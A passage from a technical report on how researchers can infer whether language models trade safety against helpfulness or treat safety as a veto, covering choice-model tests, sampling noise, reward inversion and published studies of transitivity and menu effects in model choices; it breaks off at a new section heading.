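To infer a selection rule from choices, a researcher needs cases where the candidate rules predict different choices. Most cases don't help, because one option is both safer and more helpful than the others, and every rule in this report selects it. Even good tests can fail to identify a single rule, because a weighted sum makes the same choices as a veto if the weight on safety is large enough.

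### What each rule predicts

The table assumes a chooser without noise and options whose safety and helpfulness scores the researcher knows.

| Test | Weighted sum | Lexicographic order | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the less safe of two options more helpful | The choice switches once the gain is large enough | Never switches | Never switches if the option fails the cutoff, otherwise switches as soon as it is the more helpful | Never switches if the option is outside the margin, otherwise switches as soon as it is the more helpful |
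| Lower both options' safety by the same amount | No change | No change | Can change when an option crosses the cutoff | No change |
| Add an option that the chooser then rejects | No change | No change | No change | Can change |
| Compare three options in pairs | No cycle | No cycle | No cycle | Can cycle |
| Fit models to some choices and predict the rest | Constant weights predict best | Extremely steep weights predict well | A jump at one safety score predicts best | A jump at one safety gap predicts best |

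### When a steep weight looks like a veto

Suppose response B, with safety 0.8 and helpfulness 0.4, faces an option with safety 0.7. The researcher keeps that safety score fixed and raises the option's helpfulness until the choice switches. If the weights add up to 1 and safety has weight w, a weighted sum switches when helpfulness reaches

0.4 + 0.1 × w / (1 − w).

With w at 0.8, the choice switches when helpfulness reaches 0.8. With w at 0.95, the switch would require helpfulness of 2.3, but helpfulness can't go above 1, so the researcher never sees it. The same is true for any w above about 0.86, and the choices look just like those made under a veto.

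The remedy is to make the safety gap smaller. This table gives the helpfulness at which each rule switches away from B.

| Rule | Option with safety 0.70 | Option with safety 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on safety | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Weighted sum, 0.95 on safety | Never | 0.78 |
| Lexicographic order | Never | Never |
| Fixed threshold of 0.75 | Never | Just above 0.4 |
| Relative threshold of 0.15 | Just above 0.4 | Just above 0.4 |

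With both options, the researcher can tell all five rules apart, but a steeper weight requires a smaller gap. When w is 0.99, the gap must be about 0.006 or less, and few safety scores are that precise.

### Sampling noise

A language model's answers vary, so "never switches" means only that any switching was too rare to show up in the samples. If a model picks B in all 20 samples, its true rate of picking the other option could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 samples without a switch.

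Noise can also make a cutoff look like a gradual trade-off. Suppose a model applies a safety cutoff of 0.75, but its internal estimate of safety varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. An option with safety 0.7 then passes about 16% of the time and one with safety 0.78 about 73%, so the model's choices change smoothly with safety. Varying the helpfulness of the less safe option can distinguish the two explanations. Under a noisy weighted sum, the model chooses that option more often as its helpfulness increases, whereas under a noisy cutoff, further increases have no effect once the option is clearly more helpful than B.

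Noise is a particular problem when a test adds an option, because two runs on the same menu already differ. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, worked out a correction for this noise and preregistered their analysis. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. For each text, they measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then measured them again with a third label added to the list.

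Squaring the shift makes every error count as a positive amount, so noise alone would look like an effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran each list twice. If n₂ and n₃ are the differences between repeat runs with two and three labels, the corrected figure is

shift² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2.

The difference between two runs has twice the variance of one run, so the subtracted term equals, on average, the amount that noise adds to the squared shift.

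After this correction, every kind of added label still changed the odds. On the two main datasets, an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. A paraphrase of the wrong label changed them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. As a check on the method, the same test was run on a model that scores each label separately, and the odds barely changed.

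This test is stricter than property alpha because the odds can change while the top label stays the same. On one set of banking questions, the top label changed in 5% to 6% of cases when the added label wasn't a paraphrase, and in 15% when it was. In some of those cases, the new top label may be the added label itself, which is consistent with a single ordering.

### Fitting a weighted sum

Choice models use many noisy answers at once. The most common is the logit, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted one to the choices of four language models, each with and without extended reasoning. A typical question offered two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better on everything. The fitted formula is

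ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's lead on one attribute in steps from −2 to 2, and each β is that attribute's weight. The constant β₀ captures any general lean towards A.

On new problems, the fitted formula agreed with 80.4% of the models' choices, and a more elaborate rule could do little better. Freedman and Toni presented each problem twelve times, in four versions with three samples each, and two answers to the same problem agreed only 73% of the time. Because the answers vary this much, a rule that always gives the same answer to a problem, regardless of version, could match at most about 86% of them.

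A weighted sum that fits well doesn't rule out a lexicographic order. With three levels per attribute, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce one exactly, because one step on any attribute outweighs all the lower-ranked attributes combined. The researcher therefore has to check the ratios between the weights as well as the accuracy. The weighted sum also assumes that going from low to medium safety is worth as much as going from medium to high. A model that vetoed low safety would break that assumption, and fitting a separate weight for each step would reveal the veto.

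Asking a model which attribute was most important is not a reliable way to infer its selection rule. The model's answer matched the attribute with the largest fitted contribution in 61% of cases. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the attribute with the largest fitted contribution from the prompt changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute given in the answer.

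### Fitting a lexicographic semiorder

A semiorder needs a different formula because small differences on the first attribute don't count. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, provide one. If x leads y by d on some component, the probability that x is clearly better on it is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(d − ε))),

where ε is the margin and α sets how consistent the chooser is. The same formula with −d gives the probability that y is clearly better, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With two components, the probability of choosing x is the probability that it is clearly better on safety, plus the probability of a tie on safety times the probability that x is better on helpfulness.

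With a margin of 0.15 on safety, no margin on helpfulness, and α set to 40 for both, this model chooses B over A, C over B and A over C in the car-theft example, each about 88% of the time. A logit with fixed weights can't produce such a cycle of majority choices.

Fitting means searching for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Hüyük and colleagues estimate the margins, the consistency and the reward functions, so the researcher doesn't need to know the components in advance. With one reward and no margin, their formula becomes the ordinary logit, so the two models are easy to compare on held-out choices.

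Held-out accuracy is a weak test of the selection rule if the pairs are random. Suppose safety and helpfulness are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then a semiorder with a margin of 0.15 and a weighted sum that counts safety 3.2 times as much as helpfulness make the same choice in about 93% of pairs. If noise also reverses 15% of the choices, the true rule's held-out accuracy is less than five percentage points higher than the wrong rule's. A researcher learns more per question by asking only about pairs where the two rules disagree.

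*An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026) tested how well four statistical models could learn to predict simulated choosers that followed five rules, including a weighted sum and a lexicographic semiorder. No model was best for every rule. For the semiorder, a more constrained additive model did best with 10 to 100 training choices, and a small neural network did best with 300. Raising the number of training choices from 10 to 100 improved the fit score for the semiorder by 54% to 73%, depending on the model.

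These results don't show how often a researcher would identify the right rule. Even if a neural network predicts a semiorder's choices, the researcher may still be unable to tell that they come from a semiorder. The fit score also penalised each model for the number of attributes in the data instead of its own number of parameters, so more flexible models received no larger penalty. A more direct test would fit every candidate rule to choices simulated from each rule, then count how often the true rule gets the best score.

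### Listing every explanation

A researcher can list all the rules of a given type that fit the observed choices, instead of estimating one best rule. Akgün and Gerasimou do this for shortlists with constraint programming, a technique in which a solver rules out impossible values before it searches. Ruling out values early matters because the number of possible rules grows quickly. With four options, a criterion can rank each of the six pairs either way or not at all, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible criteria and 729² = 531,441 ways to choose a first and a second.

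The cycle from the relative threshold shows how the elimination works. The chooser takes B over A, C over B, and A over C, and takes B when all three are available.

1. An option that wins a pair can't be one that its rival eliminates. So A doesn't eliminate B, B doesn't eliminate C, and C doesn't eliminate A.
2. B wins when all three are available, so C doesn't eliminate B.
3. The only possible eliminations left are that A eliminates C and that B eliminates A.
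4. If A didn't eliminate C, then B and C would both survive from the full menu, and the second criterion would pick C, as it does when only those two are available. But the chooser took B. So A must eliminate C.

A therefore eliminates C in all 12 compatible pairs of criteria. The pairs differ in whether B also eliminates A, and in how the second criterion ranks options that the first has already separated. If the chooser is using a shortlist, the researcher can be sure that A eliminates C without knowing the rest of the rule.

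The method takes one definite choice per menu, so for a language model the researcher would first have to find the majority choice for each menu. A mistake in even one of these could hide a cycle, because changing only the choice between B and C would make all the choices in the cycle fit the ranking B, A, C.

Akgün and Gerasimou also measure how easily each model fits random choices. In an experiment with four knitted dresses, 82 of 277 people made choices that no single ordering explains. One model of limited attention fitted 91.5% of these people perfectly, and a shortlisting model fitted 4.8%. But the attention model also fitted 37% of simulated random choosers, while the shortlisting model fitted about 1%. In a second experiment with five ponchos, the attention model fitted every person and every random chooser, so its perfect fit was not evidence of how people chose. A flexible rule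 fitted to a language model needs the same check against random choices.

### Working back to the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain a policy's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then tried this method on them. They paired non-toxic text with toxic text and trained a linear layer on top of a language model to score the non-toxic text higher, with a double penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round.

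The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. Joselowitz and colleagues then used them to train the models again. The smaller model's probability of toxic output was 12.4% before any such training, 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% after training with the recovered one. For the larger model, the corresponding probabilities were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%.

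This is good evidence that the recovered rewards can replace the original, but weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown objective. The researchers had already sorted the text by toxicity, so the method only had to learn a distinction they had chosen. The original training also used a single reward component, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could recover a rule for combining several.

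The recovered reward was also far from unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a recovered reward function after each of 60 rounds of training and compared eight that classified text about equally well. Some gave large penalties for toxicity, and others large bonuses for its absence. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

Some of this freedom is visible in the formula for the optimal policy, which gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. Even someone who knew both models' probabilities exactly wouldn't know the constant, or usually β, so they couldn't determine the reward's zero point or, usually, its scale.

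Neither unknown affects ratios of reward differences. For the three car-theft responses, one such ratio is the change in reward from B to C divided by the change from A to B. It is about 1.35 (0.31/0.23) if the reward is the product of safety and helpfulness, and 2 if the reward is an equal-weight sum. No weighted sum that gives safety a positive weight produces 1.35, so a researcher with accurate component scores could in principle tell a product from a sum. The calculation assumes that training reached the optimum, but real runs often don't.

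*IR$^3$* (2026) trains a reward network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains several responses from the starting model. This avoids calculating the probabilities of whole responses. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards and uses its spread to measure how ambiguous the evidence is. That spread is more useful for inferring a selection rule than a single best guess, because it can show that the behaviour is consistent with either a steep weight or a veto.

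### Implicit rewards from two models' probabilities

A researcher who has access to both models' token probabilities can use their log-ratio as a reward score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that, under mild conditions, this works for any two models, as though training with some reward had turned one into the other.

The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. If a nonsense token has a probability of one in a billion under the first model and one in ten million under the second, its log-ratio is 4.6. A word that rises from 20% to 50% gets only 0.9, although that change is the one a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

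½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The nonsense token now scores almost zero and the word scores 0.32. In a test on a model fine-tuned to use ten words about authority more often, the formula recovered those words better than the alternatives tested.

They then compared two families of models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In all 21 comparisons, the implicit reward for turning a Gemma model into a Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

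Llama wasn't trained from Gemma, so a reward that explains the difference between them needn't be one that any developer used. The weighted score mixes reward with probability, which makes it good for finding where two models differ most but unsuitable for the ratio test above, which needs the plain log-ratio. Both scores give only a total, so the researcher still has to score the outputs separately on safety and helpfulness and fit a rule to find out how each contributes.

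### Agents that keep the components apart

The selection rule is easier to infer for agents that store a separate value for each component and choose the action with the highest sum. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed explaining such an agent's choice by subtracting the rejected action's value from the chosen action's value on each component. If the agent chose C over B in the car-theft example, the explanation would be −0.1 on safety and +0.5 on helpfulness. When there are many components, they report the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages.

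These explanations come directly from the numbers the agent uses, so no one has to infer the weights. But they only work if the agent is designed to keep separate values for each reward component, and a language model trained with GRPO on a total reward doesn't have these values to subtract.

### Order, wording and borrowed scores

When a prompt lists the options, removing one moves the later ones up the list, so a researcher can mistake an effect of position for an effect of which options are available. Rajput and colleagues tested every ordering of three labels and found that a paraphrase of the wrong label shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.8 when it came first and 1.4 when it came last. Freedman and Toni presented each pair of options in both orders and varied the order of the attributes.

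The wording of the labels might also explain the shifts. Rajput and colleagues replaced the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the original text into a description. The shifts were as large as before or larger, so the names alone didn't cause them.

The form of the question mattered more. When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels had almost no effect on the scores. But taking the label with the highest "yes" score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking the model to choose from the list. The same model's choices can therefore depend on which labels are listed under one kind of question and not under another, so a researcher who reports a selection rule has to say how the options were presented.

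Errors in the component scores also make the rule harder to infer. Freedman and Toni could state each attribute's level in the prompt, but the safety of an answer the model has just written has to be estimated. Researchers usually use another model to score it, and that model makes mistakes. In an ordinary linear regression, if half the variation in the safety scores is random error and safety is unrelated to helpfulness, the estimated weight on safety is about half its true value. A logit behaves similarly. Errors also make a sharp cutoff look gradual, since some outputs scored at 0.78 would get 0.72 from a more accurate judge.

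If the judge also supplied the training reward, the model learned the judge's mistakes too. A researcher who uses the same judge may find a clear cutoff at 0.75 on its scale, even though people would rate many of the passing answers unsafe.

Tests for cycles and for the effect of an added option avoid this problem, because they require only a record of which option the model chose from each menu. They can show that no single ordering fits the choices, but they can't distinguish a weighted sum from a fixed threshold, because both produce a single ordering.

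## Do language models choose as if from one ordering?

Language models come close to choosing from one ordering when the question is simple and the prompt contains all the relevant numbers. On jokes, moral dilemmas and facts that a model has to recall, their choices depart from a single ordering by more than sampling noise would explain. The experiments so far can't distinguish whether such a model switches between several orderings or follows one rule that produces cycles.

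### One utility for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for a single ordering. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first option.

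They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with average μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The averages give one ordering, and the spreads allow for inconsistent answers.

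Larger models were more decisive and fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random triples of outcomes for cycles. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

That is good evidence against haphazard choice but weak evidence against a relative threshold, which also rarely produces cycles on random triples. Suppose safety and helpfulness are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chooser ignores safety differences up to 0.15. A cycle needs three safety scores whose neighbouring gaps are below 0.15 but whose total gap is above it, which happens in about 5.4% of triples. Helpfulness must also rise as safety falls, which has a one-in-six chance, so the chooser cycles on only 0.9% of triples. The highest rate for any margin is about 4%. To detect such a rule, a researcher has to look for closely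 spaced options.

### Why one token always fits a utility model

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, start from the way a model picks a single token. If u is a token's logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is, the model picks token i with probability

exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

This formula is the softmax. They show that it gives the exact choice probabilities of a chooser who adds random noise to each logit and picks the option with the highest total, uᵢ + τεᵢ. The noise terms εᵢ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ).

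The proof takes three steps:

1. Fix εᵢ at x. Token j loses to token i if εⱼ is below x + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ, which has probability exp(−e⁻ˣ × exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)).
2. Multiply these probabilities over all the other tokens, then by the density of εᵢ at x, which is e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ). The result is e⁻ˣ exp(−K e⁻ˣ), where K is the sum of exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) over every token, including i itself.
3. Integrate over x. Substituting t = e⁻ˣ turns the integral into that of e⁻ᴷᵗ from 0 to infinity, which is 1/K. That is the softmax probability.

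Economists call this a random utility model, with the logits as utilities. The equivalence holds for any logits, even if they are unrelated from one prompt to the next, so it isn't evidence of stable preferences. The logits for a single prompt always rank the options because they are numbers. Choosing from one ordering also requires the rankings from different prompts to agree, which only an experiment can test.

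### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster ran such an experiment with investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, which measures risk, between 10% and 55%. The model had to answer with a single letter. For seven open-weight models they read the logits directly, and for five private models they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They scored six properties from 0 to 1:

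- Completeness is the share of probability on the permitted letters. Ten models scored above 0.96, and the lowest was Llama 3.1 70B at 0.758.
- Monotonicity requires the model to prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. All twelve models scored 1.000.
- Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than another to better. All twelve scored 1.000.
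- Transitivity covers triples in which the model prefers a to b and b to c. A coin-flipper would score 0.5.
- Reflexivity requires equal probabilities for two letters that label the same portfolio.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same after the researcher adds a third that is worse than both.

The last two scores have the same form, 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds differ from what they should be. The score is 1 if there is no distortion and 0.5 if the distortion is threefold. The final column below shows the scale, which is how far one unit of utility, worth about a percentage point of return, moves the log-odds.

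| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
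| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.04 |

Transitivity is high, although Claude 4.5 Haiku's score means one in seven of its testable triples formed a cycle. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, which doesn't match its table. The scores come from log-odds averaged over both orders of the options, whereas a user who asks only once also gets the effect of option order.

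Position matters more when the options are closer in value. When one portfolio had both higher return and lower risk, position never determined the open-weight models' choice in 1,260 comparisons. When more return came with more risk, they picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility. Letting four of the models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect of position, and three of them favoured the first option even more.

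### What the added option changes

The independence scores partly measure how decisive a model is, which makes them less alarming than they look. When a model's scale is large, a small change in utility produces a large change in odds. Among the open-weight models, the independence score falls almost steadily as the scale rises, though the private models don't follow this pattern.

Dividing the change in log-odds by the scale gives the distortion in units of utility. By this measure, the added option moves Gemma 4 by about 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama 3.1 8B by about 4, which reverses their order in the table. The conversion is rough because each score is an average over many menus.

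A change in odds also needn't change the choice. Property alpha concerns only which option the chooser takes, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings stay fairly stable while the strength of preference shifts. If a model favors one portfolio over another by 20 to 1 and adding an option cuts that to 5 to 1, a single ordering still accounts for its majority choices. This can fail when the model is nearly indifferent, because a small shift is then enough to reverse the majority.

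### A stricter test

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report a less favourable result. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. From each pair, the models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life, depending on the task. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with human volunteers. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

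Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, a model that picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. Picking x over z only 65% of the time would violate the condition without creating a cycle, so this test is stricter than the transitivity score above.

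Finite samples will produce some violations by chance, so Chawla and colleagues estimate how many to expect:

1. They rank the items by average win rate.
2. They fit a curve that predicts the win rate in each pair from the gap between the two items' averages. The curve can have any shape, provided that it never falls as the gap grows.
3. They simulate 1,000 sets of choices from the curve.
4. They compare the average shortfall in the real choices with the shortfalls in the simulated ones.

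The real shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and task, and it remained larger when the test was repeated within each wording and order. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, where the probabilities fell short by an extra nine percentage points on average. In one full cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

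The first of two remaining alternative explanations is unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues reject every model in which each item has one score and all items have the same kind of noise, but the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each item its own spread. Suppose x has an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while y and z have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then x beats y 63% of the time, y beats z almost always, and x beats z only 75% of the time. These choices violate the strong condition even though the averages form one ordering. But unequal spreads can't produce a majority cycle, so they can't explain GPT-OSS's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

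The second is the letters used to label the items. In the algorithm as printed, the program draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. If a model tends to choose certain letters, its choices on the affected pairs would shift in the same direction under all eight conditions, which would look like inconsistent preferences. Chawla and colleagues describe a check that holds the letters fixed but didn't run it.

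### Several orderings at once

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings and uses one of them for each answer. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how consistent voters can produce a cycle when a majority decides each pair, and the same arithmetic applies here. Suppose a model uses each of these orderings a third of the time, from best to worst:

- B, A, C
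- A, C, B
- C, B, A

It then chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, each two-thirds of the time. Every ordering in the mixture is transitive, but these choices form the same cycle that a relative threshold produces for the car-theft responses.

In their model, ordering k applies with probability πₖ and gives each item i a score θᵢₖ. The model flips a coin with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the scores, so it picks i over j with probability

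αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)).

The fit allows up to five orderings and estimates a weight πₖ for each. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two equally weighted orderings give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
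| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

The four fits marked with a dagger converged poorly, so their counts are unreliable. The counts near 5 also need caution, because 5 was the maximum and, in simulated data, the method recovered five orderings less accurately than smaller numbers. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is better read as a sign of many orderings than as a precise count.

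In all eight fits where the estimated number of orderings was 1.00, the model's choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulations predicted. For OLMo's half-life choices, which were among these eight, the excess was 0.077, one of the largest in the study. The mixture doesn't capture the cause of the violations in these fits.

### Rivals to the mixture

The mixture usually predicted choices in unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering, and clearly better on half-lives and the Moral Machine. It was compared with only two alternatives, a single ordering with coin flips and one without. Chawla and colleagues name two other possible causes of cycles, comparison on several attributes and noise that is correlated between items, but they don't fit a model of either. A relative threshold, for example on the ages of the people in the Moral Machine task, would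 be a case of comparison on several attributes.

Pairwise choices can sometimes rule out a mixture of orderings. A single ordering can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so in a mixture the three probabilities around the cycle can't add up to more than 200%, no matter how many orderings it contains or how often it chooses by coin flip. The three orderings above reach exactly 200%. The noisy semiorder fitted to the car-theft example makes each choice in the cycle about 88% of the time, for a total of about 264%, which is more than any mixture can produce. Chawla and colleagues don't report these totals, though their data would contain them.

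Their experiment used only pairs, but a menu of three would also separate the two explanations. Given A, B and C together, the equal mixture picks each a third of the time, while the relative threshold picks B.

### Why the two experiments differ

The portfolio and Moral Machine results can both be right, because the tests differ in strictness and the questions differ in difficulty. Gemma 4 31B, which was tested in both studies, ranked portfolios with few cycles. Its Moral Machine choices fitted one ordering best but still violated the stronger condition.

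A portfolio is described by two numbers given in the prompt, and nearly everyone agrees which direction is better for each, while a joke or a pedestrian has many features and no agreed way to weigh them. This can't be the whole explanation, because four of the seven models still had counts above 2 for population, a single number that they had to recall. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one, which looks more like confusion about a fact than competing preferences.

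Differences in wording may inflate the estimated number of orderings. Chawla and colleagues pooled all four wordings and both orders before fitting the mixture, so a model with one ordering for each wording would appear to have several. In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's ranking was nearly transitive under each of two wordings, but the two rankings differed. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact table, the model's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk-neutral. Fitting the mixture separately for each wording would show how many orderings remain.

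### Longer lists

Both explanations assume that the orderings stay the same when the list of options changes. Rajput and colleagues' pre-registered test of the commercial model Jev gives evidence against that assumption, at least when the model chooses labels for short texts.

One part of the test added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label. The right label's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640, and the paraphrase took about a third of the wrong label's share. If every label had a fixed score and Jev applied a softmax, the paraphrase would have been about as probable as the original wrong label, and the right label would have fallen to about 0.49. Under elimination by aspects, the paraphrase would have taken half the wrong label's share and left the right label's probability unchanged. The observed averages rule out both simple models, but a random draw from a fixed set of orderings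 could still produce them.

A random draw from fixed orderings can't explain the effect of the unrelated news topic, which shifted the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 1.2 while taking almost no probability itself. If the labels started at 70% and 30%, they would now be at roughly 74% and 26%, or 66% and 34%, so one label would have gained about four points. With fixed orderings, an option that comes first on the longer list also comes first on the shorter one, so adding an option can't raise the probability of any other. Rajput and colleagues leave a direct test of this condition to future work, but their figures already imply that Jev violates it.

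The distortion grew as the list got longer. With labels from unrelated subjects, the typical change in the odds rose from a factor of 1.3 with four options to 2.8 with 255, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. Adding as many as 128 unrelated questions to the same request had almost no effect, so the interference comes from the options within a question. An ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, which read the labels in its prompt, was less stable than Jev. One added label typically changed that model's odds by a factor of two to three.

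These tasks have right answers, so the results don't show how far the same thing happens when a model weighs one value against another.

### A model trained on a known utility

The researchers made all these measurements on finished models without knowing their reward components. The measurements can't show whether a cycle or a menu effect came from a threshold in the reward, the training algorithm, or the text the model learned from before any reward applied.

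Buchanan and Foster also ran one experiment with a known target. They chose a formula for the utility of a portfolio, with either almost no risk aversion or a moderate amount, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until its log-odds matched the differences in utility. They trained the model directly on the desired odds rather than with reinforcement learning, but the formula does define a single ordering as the target.

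The trained models ranked new portfolios almost exactly as intended. An earlier version of the training concentrated on matching utility. Under that version, transitivity was at least 0.999, but independence fell from 0.92 before training to 0.59 for the moderate target and 0.36 for the near-neutral one. Part of that drop reflects a much larger scale. Buchanan and Foster then added training terms that penalised any change in the odds when a worse option was added to the menu, and independence rose to 0.80 and 0.95 respectively.

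Even so, the choices of the model with the moderate target formed cycles in 5 of 120 testable triples, or about 4%. Its training target had no threshold and no second ordering, so a cycle rate of that size doesn't by itself show that a model learned either one.

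## Do language models trade values off, or treat some as vetoes?

In experiments so far, language models mostly trade one value off against another, and how much of one they give up for the other varies greatly with context and wording. None of the experiments shows a clear veto, meaning a harm that a model won't cause however much it must sacrifice on other values. But most of them weren't capable of showing whether a model was applying a veto or just a very large weight.

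### Price against quality

The clearest trade-offs are between products. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better but more expensive one. Their analysis starts from a weighted sum of quality and price.

For the ten models with readable logits, price and quality offset each other. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, while doubling the ratio of the quality scores raised it by 44 points. These two effects don't show how much more quality counts than price, because the quality scores, from 0 to 100, came from another language model, and adding ten to every score would change all the ratios. The figures are also averages over hundreds of product pairs, so the share could fall gradually even if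 each pair had its own sharp price limit.

Most of the questions opened with a sentence about the purchase. Some of these cues encourage people to think about quality, such as a remark that the buyer has earned a small treat. Others encourage people to think about price, such as a remark that this is an ordinary purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often with a quality cue than with a price cue, and the average model chose it more than twice as often.

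Sun and colleagues tested a theory of human choice which predicts that a treat makes a buyer less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, while 12% showed the opposite of both and 62% matched the prediction on just one attribute. The cues may therefore act partly as a bonus for the premium product, regardless of its price and quality. Either way, no fixed pair of weights describes a model's choices in every context. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the cues, and letting a model reason first sometimes made it more sensitive.

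### Goals against harms

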